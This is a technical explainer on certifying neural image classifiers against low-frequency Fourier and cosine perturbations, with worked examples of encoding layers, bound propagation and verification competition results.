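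Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of pictures in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those pictures. An average of two rotated pictures is a double exposure, which may look like something else entirely, so a wide range of rotations can be impossible to certify in one pass and must then be cut into pieces. They found that good results on rotation would need about 40,000 separately certified pieces, which takes too much computation, so they devised a faster method in which many pieces share the same linear bounds. A band specification does not have this problem before clipping, because the inverse Fourier transform is linear and the average of two changes within the band and budget is another such change.

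Nobody can write down $g$ for some changes, such as a different pose, a beard or a pair of glasses. For these, *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) uses a latent-variable model, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the list. The obvious construction places the decoder before the classifier, but a good decoder is a deep network, so the proof requires a lot of computation. The proof also covers only the pictures that the decoder can generate. If the decoder never generates glasses, the classifier may pass verification even though glasses change its output.

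Their alternative splits the classifier after its early layers and adds a small invertible network that maps the features from those layers to the latent numbers. The verifier then works only with the inverse of this small network and the classifier's remaining layers. The decoder is used for training and for drawing counterexamples. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the chosen latent set is not guaranteed to contain every beard or pose the user has in mind. An inverse Fourier transform can replace the decoder and avoid these difficulties, because it is exact, takes little computation, and lets the user state precisely which coefficients may change.

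### One coefficient's path to the pixels

Hanspal and colleagues build their encoding network from several small modules. To see what each one does, suppose we perturb a 32-by-32 colour photograph by changing only the coefficient of the wave that completes one cycle from left to right and does not vary from top to bottom. The coefficient changes by $a+ib$, where $a$ can be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 and $b$ is zero.

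The first module, the channel broadcaster, copies the coefficients to the red, green and blue channels, so all three colours brighten and darken together, as under a change in white light. It is a convolution layer with a one-by-one filter, a weight of 1 and no bias. To model a change in colour tone, the user omits the module and gives each channel its own coefficients, which triples the number of inputs.

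The next module enforces conjugate symmetry, the mirrored pairing of DFT coefficients that keeps pixel values real. It takes half of the coefficients and fills in the others by flipping the array and reversing the sign of the imaginary parts. In this example, the coefficient at index (0,1) is paired with the one at (0,31), so both change by $a$. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) also keeps its changes to amplitude and phase symmetric.

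A few coefficients are their own partners. A 32-by-32 picture has four, including the uniform one, and their waves complete either zero or 16 cycles in each direction. The experiments in *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (2026) swap nearby coefficients together with their partners but leave the self-paired ones in place. The module of Hanspal and colleagues assumes a picture of odd width, where only the uniform coefficient is self-paired.

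They did not use this module in their verification experiments because the mask had already left few inputs. Leaving it out does not change the set of pictures, as long as both frequencies in a pair have the same budget. The network keeps only the real part of the inverse transform, which depends on the average of the pair's real parts and half the difference of their imaginary parts. Both quantities stay within the budget. Some of the inputs are redundant, since the nine lowest frequencies become 18 real inputs when nine would be enough, one for the uniform pattern and two for each of the four pairs.

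The inverse DFT itself comes next. To avoid complex numbers, Hanspal and colleagues use two real-valued linear layers. Write the array of coefficients as $A+iB$, and let the matrices $C$ and $S$ contain the cosines and sines of $2\pi km/N$. The first layer computes

$$P=CA-SB,\qquad Q=SA+CB,$$

and the second computes the change in the pixels,

$$\delta=PC-QS.$$

The first layer carries out the transform down the columns and the second across the rows. In the example, the first layer copies $a$ into all 32 rows, because the wave does not vary from top to bottom. The second then adds the contributions of the coefficient and its partner and gives

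$$\delta[m,n]=2a\cos\frac{2\pi n}{32}.$$

In the leftmost column, where $n=0$, the change ranges from −0.02 to 0.02. It is zero in column 8. In column 16 it has the same range as in the leftmost column, but always the opposite sign. Allowing $b$ to vary as well would let the wave shift sideways.

People usually draw a mask with the uniform pattern in the centre of the array, but the transform's input must have it in a corner. Hanspal and colleagues rearrange the ranges by hand before entering them, so the network needs no layer to rearrange them.

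Another module adds the photograph to the perturbation. A pixel of 0.5 in the leftmost column or column 16 now ranges from 0.48 to 0.52. A pixel of 0.99 in the leftmost column ranges from 0.97 to 1.01, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 1.

The last module clips such values to the range from 0 to 1 by computing

$$\mathrm{clip}(z)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big).$$

For $z=1.01$, the inner ReLU leaves the value unchanged, $1-1.01$ is negative, the outer ReLU turns it into 0, and the result is 1. The same steps turn a negative $z$ into 0 and leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged. A 32-by-32 colour picture needs 6,144 of these extra ReLUs, but a ReLU complicates the proof only if its bend lies within its input range. The bends are far from the pixels at 0.5, so the encoding network remains linear there.

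Mohapatra and colleagues write the same clipping function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. This formula and the nested one give the same value for any single number, but IBP can compute different bounds for them when the input is a range. If $z$ lies between 0.97 and 1.01, IBP returns the exact range for the nested formula, 0.97 to 1. For the difference of two ReLUs it returns 0.96 to 1.01, because it bounds each ReLU separately even though both depend on the same $z$.

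Such details can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* also placed layers before networks that classify speech and heart recordings, to represent small distortions in timing. When these layers used absolute values and separate multiplications and additions, the verifier solved none of 1,944 problems. Merging the linear steps and replacing $|z|$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ raised the number solved to 947.

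The encoding network passes the dependencies between pixels to the verifier, but the verifier's bounding method must also preserve them. In the example, the two pixels with value 0.5 become $0.5+2a$ and $0.5-2a$. A method that keeps these expressions captures the fact that one pixel darkens when the other brightens, while IBP keeps only the range from 0.48 to 0.52 for each. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) found in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* that IBP often gives very loose bounds for smooth changes encoded this way, and that a method with symbolic expressions usually gives much tighter ones.

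### Waves longer than the picture

Apart from the uniform pattern, the lowest-frequency DFT wave completes one full cycle across the image. A low sun that brightens one edge of a runway image and darkens the other produces a pattern closer to half a cycle. Hanspal and colleagues therefore offer an optional setting that computes the waves for a larger image and keeps only the top left part.

With a scale factor of 2, a 32-by-32 picture becomes the top left quarter of a 64-by-64 one. A wave that completes one cycle across the large picture completes half a cycle across the small one. Its height at column $n$ is $\cos(2\pi n/64)$, which falls from 1 at the left edge of the small picture to about −0.995 at the right. With a factor of 4, the wave completes a quarter of a cycle across the small picture.

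The low-frequency coefficients and their mirrored counterparts occupy the four corners of the 64-by-64 coefficient array, and every other entry is zero. Hanspal and colleagues therefore compute one small matrix product for each corner and add the four results, instead of having the network process the full array. The number of inputs depends only on how many coefficients may vary.

No wave has a larger amplitude in the smaller picture than before, so the bound of $d\hat\epsilon$ on the change to any pixel still holds. But partial waves are not orthogonal to one another, so Parseval's theorem no longer converts an $\ell_2$ limit on the coefficients into one on the pixels.

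### Limits on amplitude and phase

A user may prefer to limit a wave's amplitude (its height) and phase (which sets where its crests fall). In the complex plane, amplitude is the coefficient's distance from zero and phase is its angle, so ranges for these two values confine the coefficient to a piece of a ring. The encoding network instead takes separate ranges for the real and imaginary parts, which confine it to a rectangle.

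Hanspal and colleagues use the smallest rectangle that contains the piece of ring. They calculate the four corners of the piece and take the lowest and highest real and imaginary parts among them. These limits are wrong if the piece crosses an axis, because the outer arc then reaches further than any corner. When the phase range includes 0 degrees, for example, the upper limit of the real part is the maximum amplitude. Similar rules apply at 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

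Suppose the amplitude may lie between 0.008 and 0.010 and the phase between −30 and 30 degrees. The real part then ranges from 0.0069 to 0.0100 and the imaginary part from −0.0050 to 0.0050. These ranges form a rectangle that contains every allowed coefficient, so the conversion is sound, but about 39% of the rectangle lies outside the original limits. For example, it includes a corner with an amplitude of 0.0112, which is too large, and the point 0.0069 on the real axis, whose amplitude is too small.

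The loss grows as the phase range widens. If the phase is free, the allowed coefficients form a complete ring and the rectangle becomes a square that includes zero, so the lower limit on the amplitude has no effect. A proof for the rectangle still proves the original specification. But a counterexample may be spurious, even from a complete verifier, so the user has to check that its amplitude and phase are within the limits. Splitting the phase range into narrower pieces can reduce the loss, but each piece needs its own verifier run.

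### The cosine version

The DCT makes much of this machinery unnecessary, since it has no imaginary parts to stack, no mirror partners and no phases to convert. If $G$ is the matrix of cosine waves in the orthonormal scaling, the inverse transform is

$$\delta=G^{\mathsf T}\hat\delta\,G,$$

which again takes two linear layers without biases. Nine free coefficients are nine inputs, or 27 if the colour channels vary separately, and the range for each input expresses its budget exactly. Its half-cycle waves also remove one reason to compute a larger picture. Hanspal and colleagues note that their framework can take any transform that one can compute by matrix multiplication.

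### From a day picture towards a night picture

The same layers can also encode a change for which the user has an example instead of a coefficient budget. Hanspal and colleagues take a day picture $x_1$ and a night picture $x_2$ and compute both Fourier transforms. They then move all the amplitudes of the first picture towards those of the second while keeping the first picture's phases:

$$\hat{x}'(\alpha)=\big[(1-\alpha)\,|\hat{x}_1|+\alpha\,|\hat{x}_2|\big]\,e^{i\angle\hat{x}_1},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

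Here $\angle\hat{x}_1$ denotes the phases of the first picture, which are kept so that the objects in the day picture retain their shapes. The specification requires the label to stay the same for every $\alpha$ in the chosen range.

For example, suppose a two-pixel picture is (0.9, 0.5) by day and (0.1, 0.2) at night. Its uniform and alternating coefficients are 0.7 and 0.2 by day, and 0.15 and −0.05 at night. The night amplitudes are therefore 0.15 and 0.05. Giving both of them the day picture's positive signs produces (0.2, 0.1) at $\alpha=1$. This is as dark overall as the night picture, but the left pixel is still brighter, as it was by day. At $\alpha=0.5$ the result is (0.55, 0.3), halfway between the day picture and this hybrid.

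The halfway point arises because the inverse transform is linear, so all the pictures lie on a straight line between $x_1$ and the hybrid until the clipping module acts on them. The specification is therefore narrow. It has a single input and covers one path towards night-time amplitudes, and that path does not end at the real night picture. Hanspal and Lomuscio had earlier defined a similar set, a line between the latent encodings of two pictures.

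In the encoding network, a linear layer with $\alpha$ as its only input replaces the modules that prepare the coefficients. Its bias is the day picture's transform, and its weights are the hybrid's transform minus the day picture's. The inverse DFT and the clipping module follow. The network doesn't need to add the photograph, because the bias already contains it. The user has to rebuild the layer for every new pair of pictures. Hanspal and colleagues found this fast enough for verification but too slow for training, which would have to repeat it for every batch of pictures.

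## Why can a verifier prove a band specification when the pixel-norm one defeats it?

A band specification at the matched budget covers only some of the images in the corresponding pixel-norm ball. The network may keep its label on all of these even if it doesn't throughout the ball, because the images that change the label may all lie outside the band. Even when the network does keep its label throughout the ball, a verifier may be unable to prove it. The band can make the proof easier because each neuron's inputs vary less, so the verifier can compute tighter bounds. The set also has fewer dimensions, perhaps nine coefficients instead of 3,072 pixel values, which makes it practical to split the set into pieces and check each one separately.

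### A classifier with four pixels

A linear classifier isolates the effect of the smaller set, because a verifier can compute its worst case exactly. Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, and the correct class leads its only rival by a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights are 3, −2, 2 and −2.5, the lead on the unaltered picture is 0.4, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. After a change $\delta$ the lead is

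$$0.4+3\delta_1-2\delta_2+2\delta_3-2.5\,\delta_4 .$$

It falls furthest when every pixel moves by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives the change (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The lead then drops by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 2 + 2.5) = 0.95, from 0.4 to −0.55, and the label changes. For any weights $w$ and radius $\epsilon$, the same argument gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=-\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=-\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

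This is a case of Hölder's inequality. If a specification limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the change, the largest drop is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights, which is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, so an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.1 allows a drop of up to $0.1\times\sqrt{23.25}$, or about 0.48. The formula is also useful for deep networks, because methods like CROWN first find a linear function that never exceeds the network's output and then apply the dual norm to that function's weights, as Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) explain in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*.

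In a band, a change is a sum of waves, $\delta=\sum_k\hat\delta_k c_k$, with each coefficient between $-\hat\epsilon$ and $\hat\epsilon$. Substituting this into $w\cdot\delta$ gives

$$\min_{|\hat\delta_k|\le\hat\epsilon}\ \sum_k\hat\delta_k\,(w\cdot c_k)=-\hat\epsilon\sum_{k}|w\cdot c_k| .$$

$w\cdot c_k$ measures how strongly the classifier responds to wave $k$. Positive and negative weights can cancel within a wave before the formula takes absolute values. For example, if every pixel brightens equally, the positive weights total 5 and the negative weights total −4.5, so the classifier's response is only 0.5.

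The four DCT waves are (1, 1, 1, 1), (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71) and (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38). The classifier's responses to them have sizes 0.50, 3.55, 0.35 and 5.80. The table uses matched budgets, so every set lies inside the ball of radius 0.1. The last column shows the smallest pixel radius at which the label could change, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values.

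| Allowed changes | Budget per wave | Largest drop in the lead | Radius at which the label can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole $\ell_\infty$ ball | – | 0.95 | 0.042 |
| Uniform brightness | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Uniform brightness and first cosine | 0.052 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| All four waves | 0.033 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

All three band specifications are true, since the drop stays below 0.4, and the pixel-norm specification is false. No improvement in verifiers could change that. (These waves are plain cosines. The orthonormal scaling used earlier shrinks the uniform wave relative to the others, which changes the allowed mixtures and gives 0.24 and 0.37 in the last two rows.)

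A small band can still allow a large drop. The fastest wave of the four-pixel DFT is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the classifier's response to it is 9.5. A band containing only this wave has a single coefficient, yet it allows a drop of 0.95, as much as the entire ball. The drop depends on how strongly the network responds to the waves in the band. Smooth changes may cancel in a similar way in deep networks, which could partly explain why the runway classifier of Elboher and colleagues tolerated brightness shifts so much better than noise.

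Experiments with text classifiers also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, turned sentences into lists of numbers and compared balls around them with boxes fitted to rephrasings of each sentence. Verifiers could prove more of the boxes than of the balls. Casadio and colleagues compared the volumes and attributed the improvement partly to the size of the sets and partly to their more precise shape.

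### Narrower ranges leave fewer undecided neurons

In a network with ReLUs, let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits that the verifier has computed for $z$, the number entering a ReLU. If $l\ge0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u\le0$, it returns zero. A linear formula describes it exactly in both cases. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is undecided ("unstable" in the literature), and the two lines that CROWN draws around the bend are given by

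$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The upper line is furthest from the true value at the bend, where the gap is $-ul/(u-l)$. For a range from $-r$ to $r$, this gap is $r/2$, so halving the range halves the maximum error. If the narrower range excludes zero, there is no error.

Suppose the four weights from before belong to a first-layer neuron whose input is 0.1 on the unaltered picture. Over the $\ell_\infty$ ball, that input can range from −0.85 to 1.05, and the verifier's upper line overshoots the neuron's output by up to 0.47. If the perturbation can combine only uniform brightness and the first cosine, the input ranges from −0.11 to 0.31 and the overshoot is at most 0.08. If only uniform brightness can change, the input stays between 0.05 and 0.15, so the neuron is always active and the verifier makes no error at this neuron.

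Marzari and colleagues provide a network small enough to follow such errors to the output. It has two inputs and two hidden layers:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+4x_2),$$

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4a-2b).$$

Marzari and colleagues start from the point (0, 1) and let each input vary separately by up to 2. If we treat the inputs as two pixels (ignoring the usual scale from 0 to 1) and allow only changes that shift both by the same amount $t$, we get a band specification with one coefficient. Their paper gives the exact and IBP ranges for separate changes. The other entries follow from the formulas above with $\alpha=0$, using CROWN for the hidden neurons as well and substituting the shift directly into the first layer.

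| Allowed changes | True output range | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | −33 to 18.9 | −56 to 32 | −42 to 24.3 |
| Both inputs together | −12 to 8.8 | −46 to 20 | −12 to 20 |

Suppose a specification requires the output to stay above −40. This is true for both separate changes and joint shifts, but CROWN can prove it only for joint shifts, because its lower bound for separate changes is −42. One reason is that the second ReLU of the first layer is always active under a joint shift. Its input is then $t+4$, which stays between 2 and 6, whereas it ranges from −10 to 18 when the pixels vary separately. If the specification instead requires an output above −20, a verifier can prove it only for joint shifts, because separate changes include a real counterexample, the input (2, 1.5), where the output is −33.

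Marzari and colleagues also measured how much the ranges of hidden neurons matter in larger networks. They replaced the guaranteed ranges with narrower ones estimated from random samples, then computed linear bounds as usual. On networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR images, the radius within which the bounds ruled out a label change was up to 3.62 times as large as with worst-case methods. Their result holds only with a stated confidence of at least 99%, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense. A band specification can also narrow the ranges, but the proof still holds for every input in the set.

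Errors in early layers matter most, because later layers multiply them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they divided networks between two graphics processors and had to use IBP for the ranges of some hidden neurons. They compared the output limits with those of ordinary CROWN on digit classifiers from the 2022 competition, using an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.02. For a network labelled 256×2 (256 neurons wide, two layers deep), the limits agreed to about seven decimal places. For 256×4 they differed by up to 5.6, and for 256×6 by up to 792. These differences measure only the error that IBP adds to CROWN's own.

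### Cutting the set into pieces

When the limits are too loose, branch and bound can split an undecided ReLU into its two linear cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-input network. The first attempt gives a lower limit of −2.1 where a proof needs a positive value, but the suspected counterexample is a false alarm. After two rounds of splits, the verifier has proved two of the smaller cases and found a real counterexample in another. Splitting $k$ undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^k$ cases, so narrower ranges also help by reducing $k$.

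Input splitting instead divides an input's range into pieces. In the network with the joint shift $t$, CROWN's upper limit for the output is 20, but the true maximum is 8.8. Cutting the range of $t$ at 0, 1 and 0.5 produces four pieces, with upper limits of 6, 9.5, 7.5 and 1. The highest of these, 9.5, is a valid limit for the whole range. In two pieces every ReLU is decided, so their limits are exact.

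How well splitting input ranges works depends on the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of nine coefficients gives $2^9=512$ pieces, which is manageable. If a DFT encoding passes the nine coefficients as separate real and imaginary parts, there are 18 inputs and $2^{18}=262{,}144$ pieces. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would give $2^{3072}$ pieces, a number with 925 digits.

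A verifier can halve the range of the most influential input first and stop once it has a proof, without halving every range. But halving one range helps little when thousands of inputs vary independently. For a first-layer neuron with $n$ equally important inputs, it narrows the neuron's range by a fraction $1/(2n)$. That is 1/18 for nine coefficients and 1/6,144 for 3,072 pixel values.

The verifier PyRAT, as described in Ladner et al., splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has only five inputs. Verifying its properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Networks with few inputs can also be large. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that judges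 its output, with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems. These networks and specifications differ from those for ordinary image classifiers in other ways, so the success rates don't isolate the effect of having few inputs.

Splitting has also improved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition to $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN that discards parts of a piece once the verifier has ruled out counterexamples there. It works with both input and ReLU splitting, and can more than halve the total running time of stability proofs for neural controllers.

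The number of inputs also limits how complicated the network can be within the set. Consider a single hidden layer with $n$ ReLUs. Each ReLU bends along a flat boundary, and between the boundaries the network is linear. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines in a plane. A new line crosses each of the $k$ existing lines at most once, so it passes through at most $k+1$ regions and adds at most $k+1$ new ones. Starting from one region, $n$ lines therefore give at most $1+n(n+1)/2$, or 500,501 for 1,000 ReLUs. The general bound for $d$ inputs is

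$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

With 3,072 inputs, one layer of 1,000 ReLUs can divide the input space into at most $2^{1000}$ linear regions, a number with 302 digits. With nine inputs, the maximum is about $2.7\times10^{21}$, still far too many regions to check one at a time. This bound is a worst case, and verifiers usually settle many regions together, so it explains why fewer inputs can help but doesn't predict how long a proof will take. More layers, including the ReLUs that clip pixel values, can add regions.

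In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2025), Brückner and Lomuscio combine an encoding layer with input splitting to verify networks against changes such as camera shake. On several standard benchmarks, they proved robustness where the baseline method could not certify any cases.

### When the encoding layer undoes the gain

Having few inputs helps little if the verifier doesn't track how the pixels vary together. Suppose an encoding layer adds the same number, between −0.1 and 0.1, to all four of the linear classifier's input pixels. IBP computes a separate range of ±0.1 for each pixel. Those four ranges describe the full $\ell_\infty$ ball, so IBP again computes a drop of 0.95 at the classifier, although the true value is 0.05.

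With uniform brightness and the first cosine, the two outer pixels can change by 0.1 and the inner ones by 0.072. IBP then gives a drop of 0.84 instead of 0.21, so a proof that should succeed fails. With the DFT, every pixel can reach the full radius, so IBP recreates the entire pixel ball.

One remedy is to merge the layers, since two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single layer whose weight matrix is the product of theirs. For the brightness shift, this product is the sum of the four weights, 0.5, and IBP returns the correct drop of 0.05.

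In a deep network, merging the encoding layer with the next one fixes only the first step. For the joint shift in the two-input example, IBP gives a lower limit of −56 if it processes the shift layer separately, the same as for independent changes. Merging the layers raises the limit to −46, which is still well below the true minimum of −12 because IBP loses the dependence again in the second hidden layer. Clipping prevents merging because its ReLUs sit between the encoding layer and the classifier. If no pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1, the user can remove the clipping and merge the layers, but this isn't possible for a picture with pure black or white areas.

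The other remedy is to carry the dependence through the network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, the software library that Hanspal and colleagues used for their proofs. Its forward mode bounds every neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs. With nine coefficients as inputs, each function has nine slopes instead of 3,072. The library's backward mode works like CROWN.

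Xu and colleagues also allow sets other than norm balls, such as replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. The final step needs only the minimum of a linear function over the allowed set, which for a band is $-\hat\epsilon\sum_k|w\cdot c_k|$. A verifier could therefore keep the pixels as its inputs and use this formula in place of the usual dual norm, without an encoding network. It would have to use the formula for the hidden neurons too, or their ranges would still be those of the pixel ball. Input splitting would also have to divide the ranges of the coefficients.

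A verifier called NNV uses star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) define in *NNV3* as

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\alpha_i v_i\ :\ P\alpha\le q\,\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is a fixed input, the $v_i$ are patterns, and the inequalities limit how much of each pattern can be added. A band specification before clipping already has this form, with the picture as $c$ and the waves as the patterns. A linear layer transforms $c$ and each pattern separately, so it preserves exactly how the pixels vary together. The ReLUs remain difficult because the computation needed for exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons.

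Separate pixel ranges can be good enough when the changes are tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera in a room moves or turns by amounts such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark converts each movement into a range for every pixel, which ignores that a single number controls them all. Even so, the best tools in the 2026 competition solved 99 of the 100 problems.

### How far pixel-norm verification reaches

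Pixel-norm proofs are still possible, even on large networks. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues list 18 problems for it, which range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved every one. They don't report the radii, so it is unclear how large a change verifiers can certify on a network of this size.

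Two other benchmarks use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and their designers had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best tool solved 160 of 200 problems, proving 127 and finding counterexamples for 33. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best tool solved 178 of 200.

Certified training, which prepares a network for such proofs, makes a large difference. Konstantin Kaulen checked six networks trained this way, and only 4.99% of 60,000 attempts timed out, so most of the remaining weakness was in the networks, not the verifier. For example, on TinyImageNet at a radius of 1/255, one network classified 41.21% of the test pictures correctly and had a verified accuracy of 27.81%. The competition included 60 problems from these networks, with a deliberately large share of slow and unfinished ones, and the best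 tool solved 38.

Results were less consistent for small vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. At a radius of 1/255, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 123 of 200 problems, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof, because they removed most cases with known counterexamples.

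Memory is a practical limit for larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. By dividing the weights between two processors and assembling each layer only when needed, they reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the computed bounds. They also completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network this way. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes $\alpha$ that the verifier keeps for individual neurons. A band specification might reduce that memory use too, because only undecided neurons need a slope.

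## What have verification and training experiments with frequency bands shown?

For the reasons just given, proofs for a low band should be easier than proofs for the whole pixel-norm ball, but only experiments can show by how much. Most of the direct evidence comes from Hanspal and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2025 at a workshop of WACV, a computer vision conference. They ran a verifier on networks they had trained without targeting any band, and also trained new networks for particular bands.

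### The network, the bands and the attack

Hanspal and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, with 62,000 ReLUs in total. Most work on certified training uses this design, called CNN7, so results from different papers are at least roughly comparable. They trained it on ten-class image datasets, including CODaN, which contains day and night photographs of common objects. They ran everything on a single graphics card.

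The experiments used pixel radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, each converted to a matched budget. The bands were squares of 1, 9, 25 or 49 coefficients centred on the uniform pattern. The table below shows the resulting sets for a radius of 8/255. Its last column treats the budget as a limit on each coefficient's magnitude.

| Free coefficients | Most cycles in either direction | Real-valued inputs | Budget per coefficient | Largest root-mean-square pixel change, in brightness levels |
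|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.0314 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.0013 | 1.6 |
| 49 | 3 | 98 | 0.00064 | 1.1 |

Even the widest of these bands contains only low frequencies, up to three cycles across the picture, whereas a 32-by-32 picture can hold up to 16. Some of the specifications are also very mild. With one free coefficient and a radius of 1/255, the network only has to keep the same label when the whole picture becomes brighter or darker by one level out of 255.

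Hanspal and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library described earlier, as the verifier. They measured adversarial accuracy by running PGD on the coefficients instead of the pixels. The attack took 20 steps, each a fifth of the budget, enough to cross a coefficient's entire range twice. They also tried an existing attack that uses low frequencies, but it was weaker than PGD, so they reported only the PGD results.

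Verified accuracy stayed below adversarial accuracy throughout, with both complete and incomplete verifiers. It cannot be higher, because an image cannot have both a valid proof of robustness and a counterexample. This result is a useful check on the software but gives little information about the networks.

### Low bands on networks trained in three ways

Hanspal and colleagues tested three networks against a specification that allowed only low-frequency changes, and found that all three had non-trivial verified accuracy. One network had standard training, one had adversarial training on pictures that PGD had altered within the pixel-norm ball, and one had certified training for that ball. They ran the test first with the DFT and then with the DCT at a radius of 8/255, with the same outcome.

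The result for the adversarially trained network is the most useful, because such networks are known to be hard to certify for the whole ball, and restricting perturbations to a low band makes proofs feasible without changing the network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, trained a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at a radius of 2/255. The network classified 72.41% of the test pictures correctly under a strong attack. But when they ran a complete verifier on the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each, it certified none of them, although the pixel-norm specification may well hold for most.

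Hanspal and colleagues trained the standard network with the usual random alterations, including brightness changes of between −10% and +15% and contrast changes of up to 20%. These are mostly smooth changes. For a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a 15% increase is 0.075, more than twice the 8/255 that the widest specification allows. The network's training therefore included changes much like those in the lowest band, and a network trained on unaltered pictures might do worse.

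These tests can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of band size, because every band was centred on the uniform pattern. They therefore don't show that robustness is provable for low frequencies but not for high ones. Going from nine coefficients to 49 adds higher frequencies, but it also raises the number of inputs from 18 to 98 and cuts the budget for each coefficient by more than 80%. A cleaner experiment would compare nine low frequencies with nine high ones at the same budget. The low band would probably do better on a normally trained network, given what Yin and colleagues found about sensitivity to added waves. It is unclear how much of that advantage would come from easier proofs and how much from real robustness.

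Because the budget per coefficient shrinks as the band widens, the matched set for 49 coefficients doesn't contain the one for nine, and a network's true robustness could rise or fall. If the budget per coefficient stayed fixed, each band's set would contain the previous one and robust accuracy could not rise. One could then check whether adversarial accuracy fell along with verified accuracy, to tell whether the drop came from real label changes or loose bounds.

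The network with certified training can in principle be certified against high-frequency perturbations, because its pixel-norm certificates also cover every frequency-band set inside the certified pixel-norm ball.

### How certified training works

Certified training changes the network so that proofs become easier. Ordinary training lowers a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Training for robustness aims to lower the worst loss over the specification's set $S$ instead:

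$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over }(x,y)\ \text{of}\ \max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so every method replaces it with something cheaper. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by PGD, which is never higher than the true maximum. Certified training uses bound propagation to calculate a value that is never lower:

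$$L_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(x)}L\ \le\ L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

Here $\underline{m}_j$ is the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's score minus class $j$'s score. With two classes, the loss is 0.13 when the bound is 2 and 2.13 when it is −2, so training pushes the bound above zero, where the image is certified.

Certified accuracy can rise because the network becomes more robust or because its weights change in a way that tightens the bounds. Training based on interval bound propagation (IBP) tightens the bounds a lot. Mao and colleagues describe how it constrains the weights until the IBP bounds are close to the true ones, and they note that IBP is known to switch off neurons to gain precision. Both effects use up capacity that the network could have used to classify images.

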